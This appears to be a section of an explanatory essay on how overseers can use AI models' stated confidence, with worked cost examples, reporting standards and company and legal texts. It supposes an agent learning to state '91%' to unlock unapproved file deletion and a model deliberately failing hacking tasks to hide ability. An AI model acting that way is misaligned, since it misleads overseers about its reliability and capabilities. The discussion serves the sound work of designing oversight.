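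An overseer with a record of a model's graded answers can correct the model's stated confidence before using it. The table shows how much this correction helps for the four ways of reporting confidence compared in the first section, where 70 of 100 answers were right. The penalty for an undetected error is 5, so the overseer checks an answer when its chance of error exceeds 20%.

| Confidence reported | Cost at face value | Cost after correction |
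|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 150 | 100 |
| 70% on every answer | 100 | 100 |
| By difficulty: 90% if easy, 50% if hard | 75 | 75 |
| 100% on right answers, 90% on wrong ones | 150 | 30 |

The model in the bottom row is overconfident about all its wrong answers, but it is the most useful of the four once the overseer learns that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are wrong. No correction can help with the model that always says 70%, because the overseer can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration to an overseer who has a good record of the model's past confidence and accuracy, while an overseer without one also needs calibration.

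A correction of this kind can require little labelled data. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, tested a model that sorts customers' messages into 77 categories and gives a confidence for each choice. It was right on 97.5% of the answers it gave at full confidence, but on only 44% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. Adjusting a single temperature setting on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. If an undetected error is 2.5 times as bad as having to make a check, an overseer should check any answer with more than a 40% chance of error. That includes an answer given at 0.65, because answers in that range were wrong 56% of the time, although the stated confidence implies only a 35% chance of error.

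Even a calibrated signal can be inefficient to use if it discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a system that must cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers. With a well-calibrated signal, it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers. If the system sent the doubtful answers for review instead, it would lose no right answers, but reviewers would spend much of their time confirming answers that needed no correction.

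Sorting answers by stated confidence may also send the wrong ones to review. If stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, as Kumaran found, reviewers will mostly see answers the model is unlikely to commit to and will miss errors it is likely to commit to.

An overseer's checks also have to improve on the model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues had participants answer multiple-choice questions after reading the model's answer. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped participants notice which answers were doubtful, but their own answers did not improve. A better confidence signal would have helped these participants mainly by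 showing them when to ask an expert.

### The limits of a record

The main argument for asking a model for a self-prediction is that an overseer can audit it without trusting the model. The overseer needs only the stated numbers and the grades, and can correct the numbers without the model's help. Since outside predictors forecast the model's errors about as well as the model does, the overseer can also compare the model's forecasts with independent ones.

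However, the audit is reliable only if new questions resemble those in its record. In an earlier example, a model stated 90% confidence on every question and got all 100 film questions and 80 of 100 chemistry questions right. An overseer with the combined record will think that "90%" means a 10% chance of error. If the next batch of questions is all chemistry, the chance is 20%, which is well above the threshold for checking when an undetected error carries a loss of 10. Separate records for each subject would solve this, but they would take longer to build up, and a new subject would start with no record.

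A rule that sends only doubtful answers to reviewers also limits what the overseer learns, because no one grades the accepted answers. If the model's high-confidence answers get worse, the overseer won't notice. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would fix this. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 100 will usually show an error rate between about 3% and 7%. That is precise enough for a 10% threshold, but a hospital that can tolerate only one error in 1,000 would need a sample of thousands.

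### Holding a system to what it said

When a system acts on its own answers, an overseer also needs the confidence it states to match the confidence it acts on. Suppose an agent is clearing disk space, and deleting an unused file gains 1 while deleting a needed one loses 10. If the file is unused with probability p, deleting it gains p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 on average, which is positive only when p is above about 91%. If the agent reports that it is 60% sure the file is unused and then deletes it, its action doesn't match its stated confidence.

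A calibration test would not catch an agent that deletes files when it is only 60% confident that they are unused. If 60% of the files it marks "60%" are in fact unused, the agent is well calibrated at that level, even if it deletes all of them. Under the commitment reading, the overseer can object as soon as the agent tries to delete a file, without knowing whether anyone needs it. This is a considerable advantage when an action can't be undone.

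Suppose an overseer lets an agent delete files without approval whenever it states at least 91% confidence that they are unused. An agent trained to finish its tasks could learn to write "91%" whenever deleting files would help it finish. It would pass a test of commitment because its actions would match its stated confidence. But if only 60% of the deleted files were unused, a record of outcomes would show that this confidence was too high. An overseer who ties permissions to stated confidence therefore needs to test both whether the agent's actions match that confidence and whether the confidence matches outcomes.

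The most serious objection to relying on commitment is that a model can be firmly committed to a wrong answer. Overseers want a model that keeps its answer when someone merely expresses doubt but changes it when given a good reason, and this is harder to test than steadiness alone.

People seem to apply a similar standard to one another. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) describe a witness who confidently identifies the wrong person because he doesn't know that the suspect has an identical twin. Another witness confidently identifies the right person, but camera footage shows that he never saw the suspect's face. In their experiments, people regained trust in a confident speaker who was wrong if strong evidence had justified the confidence, and lost trust in one who was right but had only weak evidence.

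An overseer who wants to judge models this way needs to see the grounds for an answer along with the stated confidence. If a model answers "Fincher, 90%, according to the film's credits," the overseer can check the credits and decide whether 90% was reasonable, even if the credits turn out to be wrong. A model can invent its grounds, so the overseer has to do that check rather than trust a convincing explanation.

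### Questions nobody can yet verify

Overseers will want models' opinions on some questions before anyone knows the answers, such as whether a research plan is safe or what a policy will do in twenty years. A self-prediction is of little use on such questions. The overseer can test the model on similar questions that have since been settled, but the trained predictors discussed earlier often lost their calibration on unfamiliar tasks. For a moral question, there may be no similar settled questions to test the model on.

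The commitment reading still allows some tests. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a safety argument succeeds, but only 90% sure of a step the whole argument depends on. An argument can't be more likely to succeed than a step it needs, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The overseer can see this without knowing whether the plan is safe, and can ask the model to reconsider.

An overseer can also check a model's stated confidence against its advice. Suppose a safeguard costs $1,000 and would prevent a failure that costs $10,000. The safeguard is worth buying only if the chance of failure is above 10%. If a model says it is 95% sure the plan is safe, it puts the chance of failure at 5%, so recommending the safeguard is inconsistent with its stated confidence. The overseer should ask why before relying on either the advice or the confidence.

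These tests can reveal a bad set of opinions, but absurd views can also be coherent and pass. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, and the overseer still has to examine the model's reasons or find part of the question that somebody can check.

### Estimating what a model can do

Developers and regulators want to know whether a model can do certain tasks, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computer systems. They can ask it to forecast whether it would succeed. The answer is a self-prediction, because a model's view about which software is vulnerable doesn't settle whether it could carry out an attack.

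But a model has some control over whether this forecast comes true. Suppose it gives itself a 10% chance on each of 50 hacking tasks and completes five. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they would be even if it could have completed 40 and deliberately failed 35 of them. For the same reason, a model trained only for calibration can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose.

An overseer needs to know what the model could do if it tried, but the record shows only what it did. An outside predictor trained on that record has the same problem, because its training data includes the deliberate failures. High forecasts are easier to test, since completing a task shows that the model can do it. To test low forecasts, an overseer needs other evidence, such as the model's results on related tasks where it had no reason to hold back, or its performance after further training that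 rewards success.

A low forecast is therefore evidence about ability only if the model is also committed to making a real attempt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, sets a similar standard. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should be open about doing so and should not deliberately give a worse response while implying that this is the best it can do. An overseer testing whether a model is hiding an ability can't assume that the model follows this rule.

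### Asking for both in separate fields

Because these tasks need different information, a system could report two figures for each answer, in separate fields. The first would be the model's probability that the answer is right, and the overseer would expect the model to act in line with it. The second would be how often the model's past answers at that confidence were right, along with which cases that record covers. For the film question, the fields might read "David Fincher, 90%" and "70 of the last 100 answers at this confidence were right".

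Software with access to the graded answers should fill in the record, because the model usually hasn't seen them. Giving the count with the percentage would show how much evidence there is, and naming the class would let the overseer judge whether it suits the question. In this example, the overseer would use 70% to decide whether to check the answer and 90% to judge whether the model's behaviour was consistent.

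If the model has seen its record and still writes 90%, the overseer could ask what makes this question different. "I have just read the credits" would be a good answer. A model that gave no reason would be ignoring relevant evidence.

Two reporting standards separate probability from another kind of confidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts in US intelligence agencies to express the likelihood of an event with a fixed set of terms. Analysts may also rate their confidence in the basis for a judgment, such as the quality of the sources, but they must not put that rating in the same sentence as the likelihood. An analyst might write, "The government will very likely fall this year. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source."

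The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its report writers similar guidance in 2010. They rate confidence from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. The IPCC says readers should not interpret this rating as a probability. The writers express likelihood separately, on the scale shown here beside the intelligence directive's.

| Likelihood term | US intelligence directive | IPCC guidance |
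|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but only "about as likely as not" in a climate report. A language model has probably learned from both kinds of report, which is another reason to ask it for numbers.

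These standards support using separate fields, but they don't separate commitment from self-prediction. A likelihood is a stance on an event, and the confidence rating describes the evidence for that stance rather than forecasting how often the analyst is right. The rating is closer to the intervals that Yang and colleagues asked models for, where a wide interval meant that the model knew little. A system that copied the intelligence directive exactly would still have no field for its track record.

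A second field also gives users more to read. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more trusting without improving their judgment, and an impressive-looking record might have the same effect. It may be better to show casual users a single corrected number and keep both fields for reviewers. Developers could test this by giving some users one field and others two, and comparing how many of the model's errors each group catches.

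### What company and legal texts ask for

Anthropic's constitution is closer to the commitment reading. It asks Claude to be "calibrated", but explains this as basing its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the positions of official bodies. Claude should also avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The passage requires good evidence and faithful reporting but doesn't mention how often Claude has been right. A model could meet both requirements and still be miscalibrated, like the reader whose almanac might be a hoax.

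Other parts of the document concern standing behind a view. Claude should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and it should not act in ways that contradict its completed reasoning. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere first-person assertions, not to performances such as a persuasive essay a user requested. If a user asks Claude to play a confident detective, the detective's "I'm certain" doesn't commit Claude to anything.

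OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The 2024 text, *Introducing the Model Spec*, already listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour and ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The RLCR reward from the previous section gives the same order. If "confident" means 90%, "hedged" means 50% and no answer counts as zero, the rewards are 0.99, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −0.81. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should abstain, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

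OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is also a standard of faithful reporting, and a badly calibrated model could meet it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. An overseer could test either company's models by comparing their stated confidence with their record and their conduct.

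The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem by placing duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently, and providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Such a statement resembles a self-prediction, except that the provider makes it and it describes the system as a whole.

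Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. Neither article requires a confidence for each answer, and an overseer cannot use an average accuracy to choose which answers to check. If the instructions state 95% accuracy, the average chance of error is 5%. If an undetected error costs ten times as much as a check, an overseer who applied the review rule to that average would accept every answer.

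When a high-risk system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This rule applies whatever confidence the system reports.
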